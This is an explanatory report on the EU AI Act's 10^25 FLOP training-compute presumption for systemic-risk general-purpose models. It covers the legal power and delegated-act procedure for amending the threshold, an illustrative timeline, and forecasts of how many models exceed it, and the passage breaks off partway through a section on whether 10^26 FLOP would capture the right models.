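# Evidence the European Commission must gather to amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption

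## The 10^25 threshold and the power to change it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems with a particular use, such as in hiring or medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products by other companies. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 are the usual example. The Act places extra duties on the providers of the most capable of these models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market.

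The Act identifies those models mainly by how much computation went into training them. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) to train it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which passed the Act, did not expect the threshold to last. They called it an "initial threshold" in *Recital 111*, and in Article 51(3) they instructed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend it when technological change makes that necessary.

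### What 10^25 FLOP amounts to

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point form, as a fixed number of digits plus an exponent, like scientific notation. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A fast computer uses the same number of FLOP as a slow one to train the same model in the same way, but finishes sooner. Engineers use the near-identical abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second, and legal writers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes the threshold as a "per second" score.

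Ten thousand AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations.

Developers estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text on which it trains. The 6 comes from counting steps. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

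6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Trained on the same data, a model with about 107 billion parameters would almost exactly meet the threshold, and one with 70 billion would stay below it at about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate covers only the main training run, while the legal total also includes compute used for work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

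The Commission measures compute for practical reasons. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it explains that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, but concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose that figure in the guidelines, which do not bind providers, and can revise it by issuing new ones, whereas the 10^25 figure is set in the Act.

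### From the number to the duties

Under Article 52, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will meet it. The second trigger can come well before the model is finished because, according to Recital 112, training takes considerable planning and providers allocate computing resources up front. Few other measures of a model are available so early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and according to Recital 111, the full range of those capabilities may become clearer only after release.

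With its notification, a provider may argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. It must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. Read literally, this test is about risk, so showing that the model is a little weaker than its compute suggests might not be enough. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them and the classification stands. The presumption also applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that can only forecast weather, which stays outside the rules despite heavy training compute.

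Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider takes on the duties in *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. A provider that releases its model under an open-source licence also loses an exemption from some of the Act's transparency rules.

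These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Changing the threshold would therefore change which companies risk these fines.

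### Where the number came from

Compute thresholds entered the negotiations on the Act late. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer traces the idea of an exact figure partly to a July 2023 research paper, which gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous models. By her account, the figures discussed in the trilogue, the closed-door talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

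On 28 November 2023 the Council's Spanish presidency sent the member states a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It presumed that models above 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, and that models available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union had a significant impact on the internal market. Nine days later the negotiators' new text had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

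The tenfold difference matters in practice because, at 10^26, the presumption would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar who commented the day after the deal, nonetheless thought 10^25 too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Carey cites an estimate that around twenty-five models did so by 2025.

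Recital 111 gives no calculation for the 10^25 threshold. It describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability, then says that an initial threshold is needed. The Commission therefore has no official formula to update with newer data, and would first have to decide what the threshold is supposed to represent.

### The wording of Article 51(3)

Parliament and the Council left the threshold unchanged when they amended the AI Act in 2026. Their Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed many parts of the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none between them, so Articles 51, 52 and 55 remain as they were in 2024. Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for judging individual models, is also unchanged. The legislators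 rewrote parts of Article 97, the procedural rule for delegated acts, but kept the powers in Articles 51(3) and 52(4) on its list. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the thresholds, and to add to the benchmarks and indicators, in response to new technology whenever the thresholds would otherwise become outdated. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law and which Parliament or the Council can block. Most of the provision's wording affects what evidence the Commission must gather.

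The provision for amending the threshold uses the words "shall adopt", which give the Commission a duty to act. The November 2023 draft only "empowered" the Commission to update the thresholds, which made updating them optional, and the legislators used that weaker word again in Article 52(4) for a neighbouring power. The Commission also uses the weaker word in its public answers to frequently asked questions, which list the threshold among the parts of the Act that it "is empowered" to amend (European Commission, 2025).

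The duty applies only "when necessary", and the Commission initially decides whether that condition is met. Article 51(3) sets no deadline or review interval, whereas the Commission must check every year whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs changes. The Commission might still be in breach if it never considered changing the threshold and the number had plainly become outdated.

Any amendment must be necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", so the evidence has to be judged against that purpose. The phrase is ambiguous. It could mean what the most advanced models can do at the moment. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports this reading, since it is itself relative to the most advanced models. But in recital 111 the legislators used the same words to mean the current understanding of how to measure capability. They wrote that compute was a relevant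 approximation "according to the state of the art" in 2024. On the first reading, the Commission needs to know how much compute the leading models use and what they can do. On the second, it needs studies of how well compute predicts capability compared with the alternatives. It probably needs both kinds of evidence, and an act that rested on only one would depend on a choice between the readings.

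Either way, the grounds Article 51(3) gives for changing the threshold are technological. They do not include relief for smaller companies or a lighter workload for the AI Office, though these may be good reasons to want a different number.

The sentence gives two examples of relevant change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. More efficient hardware makes each FLOP cheaper, so more developers can afford 10^25 of them, but it does not change the capability achievable with a given number of FLOP. The Commission would therefore need different data for each, and the two could support moving the threshold in different directions. Article 51(3) does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Because "such as" introduces the examples, the Commission could also rely on other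 technological developments. Recital 111 is slightly broader and refers to "technological and industrial changes".

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the "thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". Paragraph 2 contains the 10^25 figure, but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the two routes by which a model is classified: high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision about that model. The plural may be left over from the November 2023 draft, which had two numerical thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and 10,000 business users, before the business-user presumption was dropped from the article. The threshold in paragraph 1 may instead be "high-impact capabilities" itself. Carey reads the power as covering both the capability condition and the FLOP figure, and recital 112 gives this reading some support by mentioning an "applicable threshold for high-impact capabilities". That reading would give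 the Commission a broader power, although high-impact capabilities are defined in Article 3, which Article 51(3) does not mention. The power covers the 10^25 figure on either reading.

The sentence also gives the Commission two separate powers, to "amend" thresholds and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", the tools for directly evaluating whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, add a set of capability tests, or do both in one act. Replacing the compute test with a benchmark is harder to fit under either verb.

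### Designation and Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. For example, if a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP rivalled the best on the market, the Commission could designate it under the criteria in Annex XIII without changing the threshold. The Commission gives capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of these criteria. The provider could ask for reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

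Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also adopt delegated acts to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria. Such an act would change how the Commission judges individual models, but the presumption would still apply to every model above 10^25 FLOP.

Designation and rebuttal already correct some of the threshold's mistakes, one model at a time, so a single efficient model below the threshold is an argument for designating that model. To show that the threshold itself is out of date, the Commission would need something more like a pattern, such as many capable models below 10^25 FLOP or many models above it that are far behind the frontier.

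### Grounds without a standard of proof

Article 51(3) gives grounds on which the Commission can change the threshold for all providers, but it sets no standard of proof for showing such a pattern. It requires no particular study, minimum number of models or level of confidence. The legislators did set standards for companies, requiring "sufficiently substantiated arguments" from a provider contesting its classification and "objective, detailed and new reasons" from one seeking reassessment after designation.

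The nearest thing to a standard is recital 111, under which thresholds, like the tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities, should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding on its own, and this one concerns the quality of the threshold, not the proof the Commission must offer for it. The Commission can still use it as a guide to what its evidence should show. A study linking compute to benchmark scores would cover capability and perhaps generality, but the link to systemic risk would need separate evidence. Recital 111 gives no figure for how strong the prediction must be and no indication of which models to test it on.

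## What the amendment procedure requires, and how far it has got

Article 51(3) sets no standard of proof, so most of the checks on the Commission's evidence come from the procedure for adopting a delegated act. That procedure determines who sees a draft and when, and who can block it, but it leaves the Commission largely free to decide how to gather the evidence.

The Commission's power to amend the presumption rests on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which governs delegated acts. Parliament and the Council must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of such a power in the law that grants it. They may also reserve the right to revoke the power and to block individual acts. They reserved both rights in Article 97 of the AI Act.

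Softer rules supplement these two articles. Recitals 111 and 173 describe the consultation that the legislators expected. In the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed how they would prepare laws, and an annex covers delegated acts in detail. The Commission's Better Regulation rules are internal guidance for its officials.

Three bodies advise on the Act: the scientific panel, the AI Board of member-state representatives, and the advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia. None of them has to give an opinion before the Commission changes the threshold.

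The table counts a step as binding only if the Treaty or an article of the Act requires it. Article 295 TFEU allows agreements between the institutions to be binding, so a court might give some of the 2016 promises more weight than they have in the table.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that a change is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art | Binding | Article 51(3) |
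| Engage with scientists, industry and civil society | Expected | Recital 111 |
| Obtain an opinion from the scientific panel, AI Board or advisory forum | Optional | No provision requires one |
| Carry out an impact assessment | Expected if the Commission foresees significant impacts | 2016 agreement, point 13 |
| Consult experts designated by each member state | Binding | Article 97(4) |
| Send Parliament and the Council the documents at the same time as the experts | Expected | Recital 173; 2016 agreement, point 28 |
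| Go back to the experts if the substance of the draft changes | Expected | Annex to the 2016 agreement, point 7 |
| Publish the draft for four weeks of public feedback | Expected | Better Regulation rules |
| Hold separate meetings or surveys with stakeholders | Optional | Annex to the 2016 agreement, point 6 |
| State the reasons for the act | Binding | Article 296 TFEU |
| Notify Parliament and the Council on adoption | Binding | Article 97(5) |
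| Wait three months for objections, or six if either institution extends the period | Binding, unless both clear the act early | Article 97(6) |
| Publish the act in the Official Journal | Binding | Article 297 TFEU |

### Who must see the draft

The European Commission's *Article 97*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, contains a single consultation duty. Before it adopts the act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state, following the principles of the 2016 agreement.

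The annex to that agreement, which appears in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016), sets out how to do this. The Commission must send the experts each draft, the agenda and other relevant documents early enough for them to prepare. It can consult them through an existing expert group or in ad hoc meetings. Afterwards, its staff must state how they will take the experts' views into consideration, and the minutes must record that statement. If the Commission then changes the substance of the draft, it must let the experts react. For example, if it showed them a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and later settled on 5 × 10^25, it would have to go back to them, though it could do so in writing.

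The Commission is required to consult only the experts whom each national government chooses. Neither Article 97 nor the annex requires these experts to know anything about training AI models, so a meeting of ministry officials would satisfy the rule. The Commission also doesn't need their agreement. The consultation will show the Commission what national governments think of its proposed threshold, but it might not expose a technical mistake in the evidence.

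Under *Recital 173*, Parliament and the Council receive all documents at the same time as the member states' experts, and their own experts can attend the meetings. If the Commission circulated a study to support a new threshold, both institutions, which can block the act, would have it well before the objection period began.

The legislators mentioned scientists only in recital 111, under which the AI Office should seek input from "the scientific community, industry, civil society and other experts" on changing the threshold and adding benchmarks. The recital does not specify the form or timing, so the AI Office could hold a private workshop, commission a study or publish a call for evidence. A new threshold would be harder to defend if the AI Office had consulted only industry, since the recital also names the other groups.

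### Public feedback

The 2016 agreement is not entirely consistent about public consultation. According to the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2016), the Commission commits to gathering "all necessary expertise" before it adopts a delegated act, including through public consultations. Under the annex's weaker wording, preparation "may also include consultations with stakeholders". Parliament took the stronger version as the commitment, and its summary of the deal, *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making*, lists public consultations next to those with member-state experts. One way to reconcile the texts is that the Commission promised the general public some chance to comment but kept its discretion over meetings with particular groups.

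In practice the Commission invites feedback by putting a draft delegated act on its "Have your say" website, usually for four weeks. Anyone can respond, including a provider that wants to dispute the Commission's estimate of its training compute. *General principles of better regulation* (2023), a chapter of the Commission's handbook for its officials, provides for feedback on "relevant" draft delegated acts, so the Commission could decide that some drafts don't qualify. It would have difficulty arguing that about a change to the AI Act's main threshold.

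The Commission chooses a number before the four-week feedback period opens. Companies and research groups can comment on it in that time, but they probably can't run new experiments on how well training compute predicts capability. Evidence from such experiments would have to reach the Commission earlier, through the engagement described in recital 111.

The Better Regulation rules have also been changing. The European Commission's *Better regulation* page lists guidelines from November 2021 and a more detailed toolbox from December 2025. In April 2026 the Commission announced a reform, and its *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026) promised "better coordinated consultations" and clear requirements for urgent procedures.

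In *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) warn that the revision lets a single Commissioner grant exemptions from consultation at their own discretion. It also sets no transparency or balance requirements for targeted consultations, in which the Commission chooses whom to hear, they write. They describe the revision as still under way in October. By 8 December there was a new handbook, according to a statement by the environmental law group ClientEarth that Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media. ClientEarth said the handbook "weakens scrutiny" and "sidelines independent expertise".

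These are general complaints from campaign groups, and neither concerns the AI Act. They still matter for the threshold because the Commission can rewrite its own guidance without asking Parliament or the Council. A future handbook could shorten the four-week public feedback period or exempt an act from it, but could not remove the consultation of member-state experts, which is in the Act.

### When an impact assessment is due

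In point 13 of the 2016 agreement, the Commission commits to carrying out an impact assessment for any delegated act it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. An impact assessment, which is a formal study of a problem and the possible responses to it, would be the most demanding evidence to produce in the procedure.

Under the agreement, such a study should establish the existence and scale of the problem, identify alternative solutions and compare their costs and benefits, with figures where possible. It should also cover competitiveness and the burden on small companies, using "accurate, objective and complete information". The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, checks the study's quality, and the Commission publishes the study and the Board's opinion when it adopts the act. For the threshold, this would mean publishing a comparison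 of several possible values, presumably including the option of keeping 10^25 and designating individual models below it.

It isn't obvious whether a new threshold would have "significant" impacts. Few companies are involved by the standards of EU regulation, but each faces substantial duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The potential harms are also large, since the same document gives easier development of chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. If a higher threshold released several providers from their duties to assess such risks, it would be hard to call the social impact insignificant in advance.

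The Commission makes this judgement about its own act, and at least one critic thinks it is too lenient. *Delegated Acts*, a position paper by the European employers' federation BusinessEurope, complains that the Commission rarely carries out impact assessments for delegated acts with significant effects. BusinessEurope lobbies on such acts, so it has an interest in more impact assessments. In its April 2026 plan, the Commission promises to assess the impact of more initiatives, but also to make the assessments "more focused and proportionate".

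The Commission has no earlier assessment of the threshold to update. It assessed the impact of its original proposal in 2021, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models afterwards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under the 2016 agreement, those two institutions assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Anyone making a first official estimate of what the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs providers, and what it prevents, would therefore have to start almost from scratch.

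Much of an impact assessment is about economic costs and benefits, which are not among the technological grounds in Article 51(3). The Commission would probably have to show first that technological change had made 10^25 outdated. If several new thresholds would then reflect the state of the art about equally well, it could use costs and benefits to choose among them.

### Adoption and objection

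Once the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. They then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament objects by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority, a weighted vote that takes account of population. An objection from either institution stops the act. The threshold then stays at 10^25, and the Commission can try again with a different draft.

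Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the number in the Commission's act. If Parliament thought the Commission should have chosen 3 × 10^25 instead of 10^26, it could only reject the act and say so. Article 290 does not restrict the grounds for an objection, so a majority could reject an act because the evidence was weak or because it preferred the old threshold.

If the Commission wants to change the threshold and the Annex XIII designation criteria together, the 2016 agreement allows it to combine powers from the same law in one act, provided it gives an objective justification based on the substantive link between them. Any objection must then make clear which power it concerns. The link would be easy to show here, because designation exists to catch models that the threshold misses. The Commission would also have to consult member-state experts on whether the two changes belong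 together.

The three-month objection period is longer than usual. The annex to the 2016 agreement recommends two months, extendable by two. It also provides for an urgency procedure, under which a delegated act takes effect at once and lapses only if Parliament or the Council later objects. The Commission can use this procedure only where the underlying law allows it, and Article 97 contains no urgency clause. If a sudden improvement in training methods made many small models dangerous, the Commission would have to designate them individually while a lower threshold went through the full objection period.

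The delegated act can enter into force before the objection period ends if Parliament and the Council both inform the Commission that they will not object.

### An illustrative calendar

The calendar below assumes that the Commission publishes a draft on 1 February 2027 and takes public comments for four weeks. No rule fixes how long it may then take to revise the text, meet the member states' experts and translate the act. The calendar allows nine weeks for that work and one week for publication at the end. It also uses the default in Article 297 TFEU, under which an act enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it specifies another date.

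| Stage | Three-month period | Extended to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes the draft | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Public feedback closes | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Commission adopts the act and notifies it in all languages | 3 May 2027 | 3 May 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 3 August 2027 | 3 November 2027 |
| Official Journal publishes the act | 10 August 2027 | 10 November 2027 |
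| New threshold enters into force | 30 August 2027 | 30 November 2027 |

The amendment process takes about seven months from the publication of a draft, or ten with an extension. An impact assessment would come before the draft and delay its publication.

A small delay in the spring could become a large one because, under the annex, the Commission agrees not to send delegated acts to Parliament and the Council between 15 July and 20 August, or between 22 December and 6 January. The annex ties these pauses to its recommended two-month objection period, but it lets each law set its own length, so the pauses probably apply to the AI Act's three-month period as well. The objection period starts only when Parliament and the Council have received the act in all 24 official EU languages. If the act were not ready by 14 July 2027, the Commission would have to wait until 21 August to send it. Entry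 into force would then slip to December 2027, or to March 2028 if the objection period were extended.

This timetable also conflicts with the compliance deadline of 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. If the Commission raised the threshold on this timetable, the provider of one of those models whose training compute fell between the old and new thresholds would have to meet the duties for systemic-risk models on 2 August, but the presumption could stop applying to the model four weeks later. To avoid this, the Commission would need to publish its draft by early January, work faster after the feedback period closed, or obtain early clearance from both institutions.

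Because of this delay, a count of models above 10^25 FLOP made in January 2027 would be seven to ten months old when the new threshold took effect, and developers would have trained more models by then. If the threshold is to reflect the state of the art when it takes effect, the Commission also needs a forecast of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

### Expiry and renewal of the power

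Parliament and the Council granted the Commission the power to amend the presumption under Article 51(3) for five years from 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 added new delegated powers to the Act with a separate five-year period from 27 July 2026, but it did not restart the period for Article 51(3).

The Commission must report on its delegated power, whether or not it has used it, at least nine months before the current five-year period ends, which means by about the end of October 2028. Article 97 sets no other fixed date for a written report on the power. Parliament or the Council then has until about the end of April 2029 to oppose an extension. If neither does, the power renews automatically for another five years, to the summer of 2034. European elections are due in June 2029, so the outgoing Parliament would have to make any decision by Parliament to oppose.

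Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Under the annex, it should inform the other two institutions at least a month before it decides. Revocation would not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had set a threshold of 10^26 in 2027, for example, that threshold would remain, and changing it again would then require ordinary legislation.

### What the Commission has done since 2024

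The European Commission wrote in its *General FAQ* of 2024 that the AI Office would "continuously monitor technological and industrial developments". The Commission said it might update the threshold so that it kept singling out the most advanced models, for example by adjusting the value or introducing additional thresholds.

This is the closest thing to an official explanation of the threshold's purpose. If the threshold exists to identify the most advanced models, the key evidence is how much compute those models use compared with the rest of the market. However, an FAQ does not bind the Commission. The second example is also legally less certain than the first, because Article 51(3) does not mention adding entirely new thresholds.

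The Commission also wrote that the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply with their duties, should not deal with updating the threshold. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the Code, including most of the groups named in recital 111. The Commission could not easily present this as its consultation on the threshold, because the drafting covered a different subject.

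On 30 July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would use the AI Board meeting of 18 September to inform member states of its plan to update the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). It also reported that the Commission preferred not to tie the update to its broader reform of EU digital rules.

*EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 3 September that the meeting had been postponed to 24 October. The delays it described involved an AI strategy for industrial sectors and the setting up of national authorities, so the postponement reveals little about the Commission's intentions for the threshold. It is unclear whether the briefing took place in October. Even if it did, a briefing about plans would not count as the consultation Article 97 requires, because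 under the annex the experts must be able to consider a draft.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of AI Act rules to prioritise that year. Bertuzzi, who saw the list, reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' summary of that report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities in its headline. The two are compatible if the de-prioritised item is the Annex XIII criteria, which fall under the separate power in Article 52(4). According to LexisNexis, it was uncertain whether de-prioritised items might still be adopted in 2026.

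The Commission can review the threshold and decide not to change it. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (9 April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

The public accounts of two AI Board meetings in 2026 do not mention the threshold. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), which covers the 20 March meeting, does refer to unspecified "other updates" on implementing the Act. Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) lists agenda items for the ninth meeting, on 17 September, such as enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents. Brinsa is a commentator summarising the agenda, so the omission is weak evidence that the Board did not discuss the threshold.

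No draft or adopted delegated act changing the threshold appears to be public as of early December 2026. The official text as of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Parliament's timeline of the AI Act, last updated on 21 October, lists the Digital Omnibus as the law that amended the Act. The Commission may have an unpublished draft. Article 51(3) sets no deadline for changing the threshold.

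The 10^25 FLOP threshold will in any case stay in force for some months. If the Commission published a draft in mid-December 2026 and allowed the usual four weeks for feedback, it could adopt the act in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Unless Parliament and the Council cleared the act early, the new threshold could not take effect before mid-April.

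## The case for raising the threshold

The argument for a higher threshold starts from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed. When negotiators agreed on that number in December 2023, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public database of training compute, estimates that Google used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, so a model at the threshold had used about a fifth as much compute. By September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model at the threshold had used about a fiftieth as much.

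To put the threshold back at a fifth of the largest known run, the Commission would have to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same figure, but by different reasoning. External experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and it does not represent the Commission's views.

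Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because developers keep reaching the same level with less compute and the Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold. They write that the 10^25 presumption covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks". A higher threshold would miss some capable, efficiently trained models. They accept this because the Commission can still designate such models individually, and they would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

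They also concede that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models with potential systemic impacts. Their recommendation therefore depends on what the presumption is meant to do. The Commission's 2024 FAQ gives some support to their view of its purpose, because it described the threshold as singling out the most advanced models.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had a similar understanding. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted for "only about 5-15 providers" and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They thought the 10^25 FLOP threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but they pointed to estimates that it would apply to hundreds within a few years.

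The chairs listed updating the threshold as one of several tools, but did not propose a new number. The other tools were a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capability or other factors, and enforcement priorities limited to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission wanted to avoid a delegated act, it could cite the same statement to support these other three.

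### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only two of those are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The presumption would no longer cover the other 23, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26.

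The chairs were counting providers, however, and the 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them and Google six. In mid-2025, then, the number of providers above the existing threshold was still within the range the chairs had drafted for, even if all 12 offered their models in the EU.

The total has certainly grown since June 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that an average of roughly two new models a month exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At that pace, about 35 more would have appeared by December 2026, bringing the total to nearly 70.

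*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a forecast for later years. It starts from the total compute available for AI, which grows 3.4-fold a year by one estimate and 6.3-fold if it follows the historical trend in training compute. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

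Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models in each tenfold size band together used roughly ten times as much of the year's compute as those in the band below, and Kumar and Manning assume that this continues. They draw models at random in each band until its compute is used up, then count how many are above each threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest model.

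The table shows their median results, with the range containing 90% of the runs in brackets. The columns for 10^25 and 10^26 count every model released by the end of the year. The last column counts only models released that year with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
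| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the real counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges. They took the method's parameters from data that include those years, which weakens this test. Mid-2025 offers a slightly better check. The midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch AI's list has 33.

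Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It projects about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Erben and colleagues, also using Epoch AI's data, projected from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. That range is too wide to support any particular threshold.

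On the median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP passes 100 during 2027 and would reach 200 in about 2029. The chairs' "hundreds" is therefore plausible, though some way off. These figures count models worldwide, and Kumar and Manning point out that some will never be available in the EU, so the figures are too high for the Commission's purposes. However, the forecast leaves out companies that substantially modify someone else's model, which may take on duties of their own.

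The Commission would also need to explain why the count is rising, because Article 51(3) requires a technological reason. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. The article lists more efficient hardware as an example. Higher spending is harder to classify as a technological reason, although the "industrial changes" in recital 111 might cover it.

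Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a given amount of compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, it gets roughly 2.5 times cheaper over the three years since December 2023. If the Commission wanted only to keep the cost of reaching the threshold at its 2023 level, it would raise the threshold to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of 10^26.

### Whether 10^26 would pick out the right models

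A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered too few models in mid-2025 for the JRC experts' purpose. Two models on Epoch AI's list had training compute estimates above it, and the total would have reached ten only if all eight models without an estimate were also above it.

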